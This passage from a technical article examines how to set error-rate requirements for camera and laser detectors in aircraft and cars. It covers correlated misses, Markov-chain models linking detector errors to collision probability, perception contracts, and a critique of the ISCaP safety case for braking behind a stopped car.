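| Braking at 4 m/s² | 0.6 s | 5 | 3 | 2.8% |
| Pilot reacts in 4 s | 0.2 s | 2 | 1 | 1.4% |
| 20 images per second | 1.2 s | 24 | 12 | about 20% |

One extra second of reaction time cuts the acceptable miss probability by a factor of almost nine. It also removes the protection against false alerts, because a single detection is enough to trigger one. If the rule required detections in both images, the network could miss the sign in only one image in 10,000. With a reaction time of 4.3 seconds, no network would be good enough, since the pilot would need the alert before the sign came within range.

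Three seconds is also an optimistic reaction time for the distracted crews the alert is meant to help. The requirement on the network therefore depends heavily on an assumption about how quickly crews react, which the network's developers cannot test with images. Taxi speed is easier to control, and at 20 knots the same aircraft would have 4.4 seconds, or 44 images. An operating rule limiting taxi speed could therefore improve safety more than a better network would.

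Car researchers have set the length of the window in the same way. *Hardware faults that matter* (2022), a study of how computer hardware faults disturb object detectors, takes half a second as the critical time to react to a persistent false object. That is 15 frames at 30 frames per second, and an error counts as persistent if it appears in at least ten of them. The paper notes that the window can be adapted to an application's safety specifications.

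The allowed miss rate in the last row of the table is doubtful. It rises from an eighth of all images to a fifth when the frame rate doubles because the binomial formula treats each extra image as an independent chance to see the sign. At that frame rate, the aircraft moves only 77 centimetres between images, so each extra image is almost a copy of the one before.

### When misses come together

Even at ten images per second, the 12 images are very similar. During the detection window, the aircraft's distance to the sign falls from 85 to about 66 metres, and the sign's width in the image grows by less than 30%. If low sun, dirt on the sign or an unusual background causes a miss in the first image, the same cause is probably still present in the last.

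A joint project of EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight software, produced *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024). The report distinguishes two kinds of error in a series of images. The first occurs when an image happens to fall on an isolated weak spot of the network, where changing a single pixel might correct the result. These errors should be independent from one frame to the next. The second occurs when the whole situation is difficult or the training data contained few examples of it, and one such error makes another on the next frame more likely. The report warns that guarantees about average performance can hide poor results in some regions of the operating conditions, and asks developers to test for these separately.

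The first kind resembles what *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) calls a momentarily missed detection, in which the detector misses an object in one frame but reports it with a score of at least 0.5 in the frames before and after. A six-out-of-12 rule easily tolerates such misses but offers little protection against the second kind.

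Tracking software often relies on the same assumption of independence. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) describes a car that a laser-based detector missed in three consecutive scans, probably because it was far away and black surfaces absorb laser light. Before the misses, the tracker had assigned a 99.9% probability to the car's existence. If the detector has an independent 5% chance of missing a car in each scan, three misses in a row are so unlikely for a real car that the tracker should lower this probability to 11%. It may then treat a real car as gone.

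Motro and Ghosh instead gave each object a hidden state, "detectable" or "not detectable", which tends to persist from one scan to the next. With the same long-run miss rate, the probability that the car was still there fell only to 87.5%. The change improved tracking with all three detectors they tested on Kitti, a public collection of driving recordings.

The same idea shows how much the aircraft's safety depends on the pattern of misses. In every row of the next table, the average miss rate is about 10% and the rule requires six detections out of 12.

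| Pattern of misses | Signs not confirmed | Multiple of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, 10% in every image | 0.005% | 0.25 |
| 5% for half of the signs, 15% for the other half | 0.034% | 1.7 |
| One sign in 1,000 always missed, 10% for the rest | 0.105% | 5 |
| Hidden state that fades by half with each image | 1.5% | 76 |
| A tenth of the signs always missed, the rest never | 10% | 500 |

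In the second row, the misses are still independent within each approach. Some signs are somewhat harder to see than others, which is enough to exceed the budget because the extra failures on signs with a 15% miss rate far outnumber the failures avoided on the easy ones.

The effect in the third row would be very hard to notice in ordinary test scores. Adding one invisible sign per 1,000 raises the average miss rate from 10% to 10.09%, but it increases the failures per sign about twentyfold. In the fourth row, a sign that the network has just missed has a 55% chance of being missed in the next image, instead of 10%. This correlation between misses fades within a fraction of a second, but the failure rate is still 300 times as high as it would be if misses were independent.

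The error from assuming that misses are independent grows with the length of the sequence. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car hits a stopped vehicle after 14 consecutive misses. If each image had an independent 10% chance of a miss, this would happen once in 100 trillion such sequences.

*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) supports the same conclusion with simulations in which an automated car follows another vehicle that the simulator hides from it at intervals. Raising the detection rate reduced collisions only up to a rate of about 75%. The length of the longest gap between detections had a much stronger effect throughout.

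### Specifying with independence and verifying without it

Pai accepts that the images are correlated and that a network without memory gives correlated answers to similar inputs. He assumes independence only to specify the requirements. To verify them, developers must test the component on realistic, correlated sequences and may not use the binomial model. The tests cover all ten of his requirements, the first of which is the budget, a probability of less than 2 × 10⁻⁴ of failing to confirm a sign.

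This reply supports the safety of the aircraft but doesn't justify the per-image number. A component that passes a proper test on whole approaches is good enough whatever its recall, and 90% recall doesn't make up for failing that test. All the evidence for safety comes from the first requirement, and testing it takes many thousands of approaches to different signs. A per-image limit was attractive because developers could test it with far less data.

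Pai also makes the stronger claim that the requirements meet the budget "by construction" and describe "the tolerable worst-case". He argues that random errors lie between perfect behaviour and consistent failure. But by that reasoning consistent failure is worse than random errors, and a network can fail consistently on a tenth of all signs while its miss rate stays at 0.1. Meeting the requirements therefore guarantees the budget only if the network's misses are independent.

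An acceptable network can also have a miss rate above 0.124. A network that never detects the sign in the first four images, when it is smallest, and always detects it in the other eight misses 33% of images but confirms every sign. Under Pai's per-image requirement, developers would reject this network and might accept one that fails 500 times as often as allowed. The per-image limit is a sensible first target for training, but developers should replace it once they have recordings that show how the misses cluster.

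Another of Pai's requirements caps the "miss ratio", the share of images missed in each sequence of 12, at 0.187. He obtains this by adding one standard deviation, 1.04, to the expected number of misses, 1.2, and dividing by 12. He gives no reason for using one standard deviation; using two would raise the cap to 0.273.

When applied to a single approach, the cap is also stricter than the confirmation rule. Three misses out of 12 exceed the cap, but the rule still confirms a sign with up to six. A network with independent misses at the permitted rate of 0.1 would exceed the cap in 11% of approaches, almost always without a missed alert. If developers instead apply the cap to the average over many approaches, it is redundant because they already have to meet the stricter limit of 0.1.

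### Writing requirements for sequences

A requirement can refer to a sequence directly. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) presents a formal language for writing conditions that link objects across frames, which a program can check against recorded data. In one example, the system relabels a cyclist as a pedestrian two frames later. Engineers can forbid any such change or, if that is too strict, require the correct class in at least four out of five frames. Checking this on a recording does not require assuming that errors in different frames are independent, because the recording already includes any clustering of errors.

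SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake for pedestrians, has a target of the same form. In 99% of sequences of five images, the component must miss a pedestrian at most once. SMIRK also limits missed pedestrians to 7% per image. If misses are independent and occur at that rate, the binomial formula gives more than one miss in 4.2% of sequences, about four times the 1% that the target allows. Meeting the target would require a per-image miss rate of about 3.3%. Anyone who tested only the 7% limit could therefore approve a component that clearly fails the sequence target.

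Deriving an allowed miss rate per image from a tolerable rate of failed encounters requires a formula. *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety case for perception in automated driving, calls this formula a linking expression. It uses the probabilities of errors in single frames to bound the probability of a dangerous sequence of errors. The expression may differ between driving conditions, because a condition such as rain can change both how often errors occur and how they follow one another. Pai's binomial formula is a linking expression for conditions in which errors are scattered.

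For the aircraft, a more cautious expression would treat scattered and persistent misses separately:

failures per sign = share of signs that the network misses persistently + binomial probability for the rest

Scattered misses at a rate of 10% use up 5 × 10⁻⁵ of the budget and leave 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, so the network may persistently miss at most one sign in about 6,700. Halving the scattered misses to 5% makes their contribution negligible, but relaxes the limit on persistent misses only to one sign in 5,000. Once a network has reached 90% recall on ordinary signs, raising recall further helps very little, because most of the remaining risk comes from the few signs that the network persistently misses.

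## Mathematical models of the vehicle and its detector together

In the aircraft example, the network always gets 12 images because the aircraft keeps its speed until the crew reacts. In a car that brakes automatically, the number of images depends on the detector's output. If the detector reports a pedestrian early, the car slows down, and the detector gets more images before the car arrives than it would if it had missed the pedestrian. Engineers call this a closed loop, in which perception affects the vehicle's motion and that motion changes what perception receives next. Counting misses on recorded images leaves out this loop because the car's path was already fixed when the images were recorded.

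### From a confusion matrix to a collision probability

A confusion matrix is a table of how often a detector reports each class for each true class. Suppose that, for pedestrians more than 20 metres away, a detector reports "pedestrian" in 94% of cases, "other object" in 4% and "nothing" in 2%. If the controller brakes only for pedestrians, the car has a 94% chance of slowing down and a 6% chance of carrying on. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, state the general rule:

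probability of moving from state s to state s′ = sum of the confusion-matrix entries for all reports that make the controller take the car from s to s′

These probabilities define a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present one. In a small example, a car approaches a pedestrian at 16 metres per second (58 km/h) and acts on one detector report per second. If the detector reports the pedestrian, the car slows by 8 metres per second before it moves on, and if the detector misses, the car holds its speed.

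| Present state | After a report | After a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m away, fast | 32 m, slow | 24 m, fast |
| 32 m, slow | stopped | 24 m, slow |
| 24 m, slow | stopped | 16 m, slow |
| 16 m, slow | stopped | 8 m, slow |
| 8 m, slow | stopped | collision |
| 24 m, fast | 16 m, slow | 8 m, fast |
| 8 m, fast | collision | collision |

Let f be the miss probability beyond 20 metres and n the miss probability closer in. Three routes through the table end in a collision, and their probabilities add up:

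P(collision) = f² + f(1 − f)n² + (1 − f)f²n²

The first term covers a car that fails to detect the pedestrian at 40 metres and again at 24 metres, while still moving fast. In the second, the car misses the pedestrian at 40 metres, slows at 24 metres and then misses twice more. In the third, it slows at once and then misses four times in a row.

Two detectors can both miss 4% of pedestrians, averaged over the five distances, but lead to different collision rates. With a detector that misses 6% of the far pedestrians and 1% of the near ones, the car hits one pedestrian in 277. With one that misses 2% of the far pedestrians and 7% of the near ones, it hits about one in 2,000. Missing a near pedestrian is less dangerous for this car because it has usually slowed down by then and has another chance to detect the pedestrian.

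The controller matters as much as the detector. If the car also slows when the detector reports "other object", the first detector's far miss rate falls from 6% to 2% without any retraining, and the car hits one pedestrian in about 2,500. However, the car then also slows for objects such as dustbins.

### Running the chain backwards

Suppose the car may hit at most one pedestrian in 100,000 encounters, the same ratio used earlier to divide an accident rate among components. Setting the formula equal to 10⁻⁵ and solving for f gives the highest miss rate allowed at far range for each miss rate at near range.

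| Near miss rate | Highest far miss rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.32% |
| 1% | 0.31% |
| 5% | 0.21% |
| 10% | 0.09% |

So the target defines a curve of acceptable error rates rather than a single rate, and developers can choose the point on it that is easiest to reach. Reducing the near miss rate from 1% to zero has almost no benefit.

Increasing the detector's range from 40 to 56 metres gives it one more chance to report while the car is moving fast, which raises the acceptable far miss rate at n = 1% from 0.31% to about 2.1%.

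These calculations assume that the chance of a miss doesn't depend on earlier misses. If a pedestrian missed at 40 metres has a 50% chance of being missed again at 24, a detector that meets the 0.31% limit lets the car hit about one pedestrian in 650. Engineers can correct the chain by adding "missed last time" to the state, as with the hidden state in the tracking example, but they then need data on how often one miss follows another.

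Badithela and colleagues ran the calculation forwards on a larger example. Their car drives along a road of 65 cells, must stop in cell 56 if there is a pedestrian on the pavement beside cell 57, and must not stop otherwise. They wrote these requirements in temporal logic, a formal notation with operators such as "always" and "eventually", and used a program called a model checker to calculate how likely the chain was to satisfy them.

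The invented detector in the paper's main example recognises a pedestrian 67% of the time, calls the pedestrian another object 13% of the time and reports nothing 20% of the time. A car that starts at ten cells per step can reduce its speed by only one unit in each step, so it has to slow down nine times in a row and then recognise the pedestrian in the tenth step. The controller slows for other objects too, so mistaking the pedestrian for one prevents a correct stop only in the tenth step. The probability of stopping correctly is therefore 0.8⁹ × 0.67, or about 9%. (The paper gives 0.895, which is ten times too high.)

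Badithela and colleagues also varied precision and recall. Higher recall with lower precision made the car more likely to stop both for a pedestrian and for no reason, so maximising either score cannot satisfy all the requirements. Their scenes are static, and they use the same confusion matrix at every distance. They did not work backward from a given requirement to find the best confusion matrices, but left that to future work.

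In *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Lane and colleagues (2024) retrained detectors in a simulated car, penalizing them according to how badly the car broke four rules, on collisions, clearance, needless braking and progress. The retrained detectors gave better system-level safety in simulation than the originals. This method may well produce a better detector, but it doesn't produce an error rate that a separate test team could check.

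### A taxiing aircraft

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applied the same method to a real network, TaxiNet, which is part of an experimental Boeing system. TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate an aircraft's distance from the centre line of a taxiway and its angle to that line. A controller then steers the aircraft left, right or straight ahead. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and within 35 degrees of its direction.

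The analysts divided position into five zones and heading into three, and built the confusion matrices from 11,108 labelled images. The network picks the right position zone for 84% of images taken on the centre line, but for only 25% in the outermost left zone and 36% in the outermost right zone. The analysts attribute its better performance on the centre line to training mainly on aircraft that were following it. In the closed loop, an error moves the aircraft to where further errors are more likely.

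The published chain is small enough to follow by hand. An aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight. The network classifies 30% of images from this state as heading left, which is the main reason the controller has a 27% chance of steering right at the first decision. If it does, the aircraft is then right of centre and heading right. At the next decision, it has a 20% chance of continuing straight into the outermost zone, and from there a 17% chance of leaving the taxiway at the following decision. Adding up all routes over three decisions gives a 0.9% probability of leaving the taxiway and a 1.7% probability of turning too far.

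Păsăreanu and colleagues also modelled a run-time guard, a set of rules that reject an image when the activity inside the network resembles a pattern associated with large errors. The guard accepts 82% of images, and on those accuracy rises only from 62% to 66% for position and from 70% to 76% for heading. Yet over the same three decisions, the probability of leaving the taxiway falls to 0.4% and that of an excessive turn to 0.8%, less than half their earlier values. The guard happens to remove many of the errors that matter most, halving the share of right-heading images that the network classifies as left-heading.

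The exact figures may be unreliable because the model treats image rejections as independent events. In the model, when the guard rejects an image, the aircraft stands still and takes another, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row. The model gives ten rejections in a row a probability of about three in 100 million, but one cause can spoil all ten images, as with the no-entry signs.

The choice of zones matters even more. A later paper on the same data uses three wide position zones instead of five. Although the network places 96% of centre-zone images correctly with these zones, the same calculation gives a 13% chance of leaving the taxiway within three decisions, compared with 0.9% for the five-zone model. The chance is higher because one steering decision moves the aircraft one zone sideways in both models, however wide the zone is. Anyone who uses such a chain to set a requirement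 should first check its steps against the real vehicle's motion.

The analysis explicitly assumes a fixed distribution of images and a representative data set. It also uses confidence intervals to account for the limited number of images, but the computation timed out after two hours for horizons longer than four steps.

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, address both problems. They replace each error rate in the chain with an interval that the data support, and use the model checker to find the worst combination of rates within those intervals. This gives a nested guarantee that, with a stated confidence in the data, the system is safe with at least a stated probability. For a new environment, they collect fresh data and calculate the probability that the new error rates lie within the old intervals.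 Wider intervals are more likely to cover the new environment, but they weaken the safety bound.

In tests on an artificial task and on a simulated car that has to climb a hill, the check reliably distinguished familiar conditions from altered ones. The method produces a separate probability for each state, and Peper and colleagues recommend summarising these by their median, because states with little data lower the minimum. This choice is questionable because the median can stay high when the error rates in almost half of the states have drifted out of their intervals, and the states with little data may be the dangerous ones.

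### The weakest assumption about a network

A requirement can also be derived from the controller, without using error rates. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) remove the camera and the network from the taxiing model and let the controller receive any estimates. A program finds every state in which the aircraft has left the taxiway or turned too far, then works backwards to rule out the estimates that would lead there. The remaining sequences of estimates are the weakest assumption, meaning that the modelled aircraft stays safe if the network produces only these sequences, and that any other network can cause a failure.

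With three zones and three headings, the network has nine possible outputs. When the aircraft is between 2.7 and 8 metres right of the centre line and heading right by more than about 12 degrees, three of them are acceptable, because the controller turns left in response to each. One is the correct output, one places the aircraft in the centre zone, and one gives its heading as straight. An ordinary accuracy test would count the last two as errors, so it would be stricter than safety requires. Boeing has used such rules to help work out its requirements for the network.

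The method also works with finer grids. With 101 position zones, and so 303 possible outputs, the program took 82 seconds to produce an assumption with 301 states. Finding a network that satisfies the assumption is much harder. Păsăreanu and colleagues turned the assumption into a run-time monitor and calculated how likely two versions of the network were to break it. Over long runs the probability approached one for both, although more slowly for the more accurate version. One should expect this when the assumption allows no exceptions, since a network that breaks it in one decision out of 1,000 has a 63% chance of doing so within 1,000 decisions. The monitor also has to be stricter than the rules above, because it receives only the network's estimates and not the aircraft's true position.

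### Perception contracts

A perception contract assigns to each true state a set of acceptable estimates. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines it by two conditions. Conformance means that the detector's estimate falls within the set in every environment the contract covers. Correctness means that the vehicle stays safe whichever estimate in the set the controller receives. If both conditions hold, the whole system is safe.

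Take a car whose controller corrects half of the estimated distance from the lane centre at each step. If the car is x metres to the right of the centre and the detector's estimate is too high by e metres, its next position is

x′ = x − 0.5(x + e) = 0.5(x − e)

The car stays within 1 metre of the centre only if e lies between x − 2 and x + 2. In the middle of the lane, an error of up to 2 metres in either direction is harmless. At the right-hand limit, the detector can safely overstate the distance by up to 3 metres but understate it by only 1. A single accuracy figure for the whole lane would have to use the strictest bound.

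Hsieh, Li and colleagues, in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, built such sets using both the detector and the control program. The 2021 version of the work, *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, describes fitting the centre of each set to the detector's actual outputs, then analysing the control program to find a size and shape that keep the vehicle safe. A contract therefore depends on a particular network, unlike the weakest assumption.

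*Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) supplies the theory, in which an estimate is acceptable if the action that follows preserves an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, remains true after every step and implies safety. An invariant that is too strict can make the contract impossible to satisfy. For example, if a lane-keeping car must move closer to the centre line at every step, no realistic detector can satisfy the contract, because when the car is almost on the line, even an excellent detector will sometimes place it on the wrong side. Applying the condition only when the car is some way from the line solves the problem without endangering anyone.

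Astorga and colleagues wrote a program that learns contracts from images, and tried it on a lane-tracking vehicle and a farm robot that follows crop rows. They acknowledge that nobody can prove a detector conforms to its contract, because there is no formal definition of which images belong to which true state. Evidence of conformance therefore has to come from testing.

Those tests show that real detectors do not always satisfy their contracts. Li and colleagues studied a simulated aircraft that lands by camera from 2.3 kilometres away, under varying daylight and sun angles. Their program repeatedly discarded lighting conditions in which the estimates were poor, until it could find a provably correct contract for the remaining conditions. On 40,000 samples, the detector's estimates satisfied that contract 92.4% of the time. For a drone flying through gates, the figure was 72.4%.

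The proof of safety requires 100%, so strictly speaking it applies to neither system. Still, 30 simulated landings in the accepted conditions were safe, while eight out of ten in the discarded conditions failed. The drone passed all 20 flights in accepted conditions and failed 19 out of 20 outside them. The method is evidently good at finding bad conditions. One that a designer might easily have overlooked was a region of nearly normal daylight in which sun glare hid the runway markings.

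About 1.4% of the estimates in the 30 landings broke the contract, or roughly 14 per landing, and none led to a failure. The contract is sufficient for safety but not necessary, and an aircraft can tolerate a brief violation. A developer would need to know how many violations in a row it can tolerate, which the conformance percentage doesn't show. Thirty safe landings can't settle the question either, because they are compatible with a failure rate of almost one in ten.

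Recent work uses contracts for more than a one-off proof. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) looks for the range of conditions in which the vehicle stays safe and also settles towards its intended path. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) works backwards from the estimate to give the controller a measure of how far wrong each estimate may be, so that it can allow for the error. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) also works backwards from the estimate, using the possible true states and their risks to correct it while the system is running.

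### A language for requirements on sequences

Engineers can use spatio-temporal perception logic, the language used in the earlier example of the relabelled cyclist, to specify which errors the vehicle can tolerate. It has variables for objects and moments in time, operators such as "always", and operations on regions, such as overlap. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* uses it, for example, to require that the system assign a class to each new object within one second.

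The paper's motivating case is the fatal Uber crash in Tempe in 2018, where the sensors detected the pedestrian but the software kept changing the pedestrian's class and so could not predict the pedestrian's path. An earlier logic could express a rule against changing classes. The new one can also express geometric rules, such as requiring that a car's bounding boxes in successive frames overlap by at least 10%, or that every three-dimensional box contain at least one laser point. These checks can be run without correct labels, and they exposed inconsistent labels in public driving data sets.

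Checking arbitrary formulas can take an impractical amount of computing time, so the published tool restricts how they may use time variables. The numbers in a formula, such as the one second or the 10%, have to come from outside the logic, and a chain like the one for the braking car can supply them. Nearly all the collisions in that chain follow two misses in a row at high speed, so a suitable requirement would be that whenever a pedestrian is in the car's path within 40 metres and the car is travelling faster than 8 metres per second, the detector must report the pedestrian in at least one of any two consecutive checks.

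## A worked safety case for a car that must stop behind a stopped car

A safety case for a self-driving car has to connect a claim about crashes to a claim about its detector, but published cases often state both without connecting them. *The missing link* gives an example from an earlier template. One claim limits the car to 89 crashes per million miles, and another states that a detector "correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of images containing traffic lights". The template doesn't show how the detection rate affects the crash rate. Rick Salay, Krzysztof Czarnecki and colleagues, at the University of Waterloo and the car-parts maker DENSO, wrote a template for the missing steps, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP). They filled it in for one hazard, using the measured miss rates of a real laser-based detector.

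### Three factors and a list of conditions

Most detector errors do no harm. ISCaP groups the harmful ones into hazardous misperception patterns. Each pattern describes a scenario in which a certain behaviour of the car would end in a crash, and every sequence of detector errors that would make the car behave that way. For example, a car waiting to turn left must not start while an oncoming vehicle is close. It might start anyway if the detector misses the oncoming vehicle, or puts it in the wrong place, for several frames in a row.

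The probability of a crash from one such pattern is a product of three factors:

P(crash) = P(scenario) × P(pattern | scenario) × P(crash | scenario and pattern)

The vertical bar means "given". How often the scenario occurs depends on the roads and hardly at all on the detector. How often the pattern occurs within the scenario is the factor that developers can lower by retraining the detector. To estimate the last factor, analysts can run simulations with injected errors or make the conservative assumption that every occurrence of the pattern ends in a crash.

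The product covers the whole scenario only if a crash cannot happen without the pattern. ISCaP makes this a separate claim. Analysts can support it with fault trees, or by simulating random drives and checking that every crash contains the pattern.

For the whole detector, the analysts add up the products for all patterns, plus a residual for crashes that no pattern covers. The patterns must not overlap, so analysts turn any overlap into a pattern of its own. Salay and colleagues suggest basing the residual on a US list of pre-crash scenarios that accounts for 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, which leaves 0.6%. They acknowledge that this assumes data on human drivers' crashes also apply to automated cars. That assumption is doubtful for a detector, which can fail on sights that no driver would misread. The 0.6% is also a share of crashes, so analysts must multiply it by a crash rate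 before adding it to the other terms.

A further split deals with driving conditions that change how often the detector errs but not what the car has to do, such as the colour of another vehicle:

P(pattern | scenario) = sum over all conditions of P(condition | scenario) × P(pattern | scenario and condition)

Cases that meet none of the listed conditions form a "nominal" condition. The weights can come from weather records or vehicle sales figures, but they have to fit the scenario. For example, heavy rain is more common than usual in a scenario with a slippery road.

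Because the calculation treats the car's motion separately from its perception, developers who retrain the detector only have to measure its miss rates again. The rest of the calculation stays the same.

### Why 14 misses

A car driving through a small city at 40 km/h (11.11 metres per second) approaches a stopped car. It should brake comfortably, at 2.01 metres per second squared, and stop 4 metres behind the stopped car. It therefore has to start braking 34.7 metres away from that car, and the braking lasts 5.5 seconds, or 55 frames at ten frames per second.

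If the tracker loses the stopped car, the controller treats the road as clear and may accelerate at up to 3.02 metres per second squared. When the tracker finds the stopped car again, the controller can brake at no more than 2.86 metres per second squared. Salay and colleagues used physics and simulation together to find that the shortest dangerous interruption in tracking lasts 0.48 seconds and begins 19.65 metres from the stopped car.

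Simple mechanics gives nearly the same answer. At 19.65 metres, the braking car has slowed to 7.9 metres per second. If it then accelerates for 0.48 seconds, it reaches 9.4 metres per second with 15.5 metres left. Emergency braking needs 15.4 metres to stop it.

At ten frames per second, 0.48 seconds rounds up to five frames. The tracker drops an object only after nine missed frames in a row, so the detector has to miss the stopped car 9 + 5 = 14 times before a crash is possible.

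The threshold of 14 misses depends heavily on the rest of the car. Its emergency braking rate of 2.86 metres per second squared is weak. With brakes that reach 7 metres per second squared, the same calculation gives a shortest dangerous interruption of 0.89 seconds and a threshold of 18 misses. If the car kept its original brakes but coasted during the interruption instead of accelerating, the shortest dangerous interruption would be 1.09 seconds and the threshold would be 20 misses.

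The figure also assumes that the tracker is already tracking the stopped car when braking should start, because it cannot bridge a gap in detections before it has had any. If the detector misses the stopped car from the outset, the moving car continues at 11.11 metres per second. It has 13.1 metres left before emergency braking becomes too late, and covers them in just under 1.2 seconds. Twelve missed frames are then enough for a crash, so the claim that a crash requires at least 14 is false for a stopped car that the tracker has not yet picked up.

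### From miss rates to a bound

The safety case defines the pattern as at least 14 misses during the approach, consecutive or not. This definition is cautious because it includes harmless cases, such as two separate runs of nine misses, where the tracker compensates for both runs and the car stops normally. Salay and colleagues still set the probability of a crash, given the pattern, to 1.

The measure counts only misses of the vehicle directly ahead. Missing a parked car or a cyclist on the pavement in the same frame does not affect the result, though it would lower ordinary recall.

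They took the miss rates from the KITTI dataset, whose recordings show Karlsruhe in clear summer daylight. They singled out one condition, crowded scenes with more than ten objects within 40 metres, because they expected more misses there.

| | Nominal | Crowded |
|---|---|---|
| Share of scenes | 96.5% | 3.5% |
| Share used in the calculation (upper limit) | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| Test frames with a car ahead | 1,479 | 67 |
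| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| 99% bound on the miss rate | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Probability of 14 or more misses in 55 frames | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Contribution to the total | 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.86 × 10⁻⁵ |

As in the aircraft example, the probability of 14 or more misses comes from the binomial formula, which assumes that misses are independent. The two contributions add up to 9.98 × 10⁻⁵, or about one dangerous approach in 10,000.

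The test frames match the scenario only loosely. They include moving cars as well as stopped ones, though Salay and colleagues argue that this makes no difference to a detector that processes one frame at a time. The stated selection rule also sets no distance limit, although the whole approach takes place within 35 metres, where a laser-based detector probably performs better than at longer distances.

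### The effect of testing only 67 crowded frames

The detector missed a smaller share of cars in crowded scenes, but these scenes supply 89% of the bound because their sample is small. The measured miss rate of 4.5% comes from only three misses in 67 frames, so its 99% bound is more than twice as high. The binomial formula magnifies this difference, and raising the miss rate from 4.5% to 11% makes 14 misses in 55 frames almost 20,000 times as likely.

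If Salay and colleagues had tested 1,479 crowded frames and measured the same 4.5% miss rate, the bound on that rate would have been 5.9%. The total would have fallen to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, a ninth of the published figure, with no change to the detector. Using the measured rates without allowing for sampling error gives a total of 5.9 × 10⁻⁷, and crowded scenes account for less than 1% of it.

This matters because the template is also meant to guide development by showing which conditions contribute most to the risk. A team should record more crowded scenes before acting on the breakdown and retraining its detector on crowds, because the data provide no evidence that the detector performs worse there.

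The allowance for sampling error is also too small. Salay and colleagues approximate the binomial distribution with a normal one, which they accept for samples of more than 30 frames, but the approximation is poor when the sample contains three misses. An exact calculation at the same confidence level raises the bound for crowded scenes from 11.0% to 15.4%, and the total rises to 1.6 × 10⁻³, 16 times the published value. The published figure is therefore too low to be a 99% bound on the risk, although it is too high as an estimate of it.

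### Per frame and per hour

The remaining factor is how often the car approaches a stopped car. Salay and colleagues assume one at every intersection, with intersections 500 metres apart. The car covers 1.11 metres per frame, so about one frame in 450 is the end of such an approach, a probability of 0.0022. The product of the three factors is

0.0022 × 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ × 1 = 2.2 × 10⁻⁷

This figure resembles the rates that carmakers and regulators discuss, but it is a probability per frame, and an hour of driving contains 36,000 frames. The hourly rate is therefore about 8 × 10⁻³, or one crash in 125 hours. The car makes 80 approaches an hour and crashes in one of every 10,000, which gives the same rate.

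One crash in 125 hours is about 8,000 times a limit of one collision per million hours, the kind of figure used earlier to divide a budget among components. At 40 km/h, it is about 320 crashes per million miles from this hazard alone, which exceeds even the 89 in the sample claim.

A footnote to the European Union rules for fully automated vehicles gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion only, because the rules leave the acceptance criteria to the manufacturer. Guidance from the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, lets manufacturers choose the unit as well, and lists rates of fatalities, injuries and collisions and the energy of impact as options. Converted to an hourly rate, the published bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ is almost 80,000 times the footnote's figure, although it counts crashes of any severity rather than deaths. The two numbers look close only if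 their units are ignored, and a figure like 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is per frame, per hour or per kilometre.

The result is an upper bound, not a forecast. Using the measured miss rates instead of the 99% bounds gives one crash in about 21,000 hours. Some of those crashes would be slight, since the pattern includes any approach in which the car can no longer stop in time, even if it is barely moving on impact. ISCaP allows for this by repeating the argument for each level of severity, with its own scenario speeds and number of misses, but the worked case has only one level.

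A developer can also use the template from the top down to derive a requirement. Suppose at most one crash per million hours is acceptable from this hazard. With 80 approaches an hour, the probability of 14 or more misses must stay below 1.25 × 10⁻⁸ per approach. The binomial formula then gives a maximum miss rate of 3.8% in every condition.

The 3.8% limit is close to the 5.2% miss rate the detector achieved on nominal frames. Because a crash takes 14 misses, a small improvement in the miss rate greatly reduces the calculated crash rate. Like the aircraft's per-image limit, the 3.8% limit is sufficient only if misses are independent.

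### A tracker with a shorter memory

The tracker drops an object after nine consecutive misses. That number is a design choice, and changing it affects the result more than most improvements to a detector would. The next table varies only this number and keeps the published miss rates and their 99% bounds fixed.

| Tracker drops a car after | Misses needed | Bound per approach | At most one crash in | Share from crowded scenes |
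|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 misses | 8 | 4.0 × 10⁻² | 19 minutes | 28% |
| 5 misses | 10 | 6.4 × 10⁻³ | 2 hours | 50% |
| 7 misses | 12 | 8.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 14 hours | 74% |
| 9 misses (published) | 14 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 125 hours | 89% |
| 11 misses | 16 | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,400 hours | 96% |

With a tracker that drops a car after three misses, the bound is about 400 times as high, at three crashes an hour. The condition that accounts for most of the bound also changes. At eight misses it is ordinary scenes, because a 6.7% miss rate produces eight misses in 55 frames fairly often.

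The bound of three crashes an hour is too pessimistic to be useful for a tracker with a short memory, because the pattern counts misses in any order. Eight misses scattered over 55 frames would seldom include three in a row, and a short loss of the track does no harm. Engineers would need a pattern that counts runs of misses.

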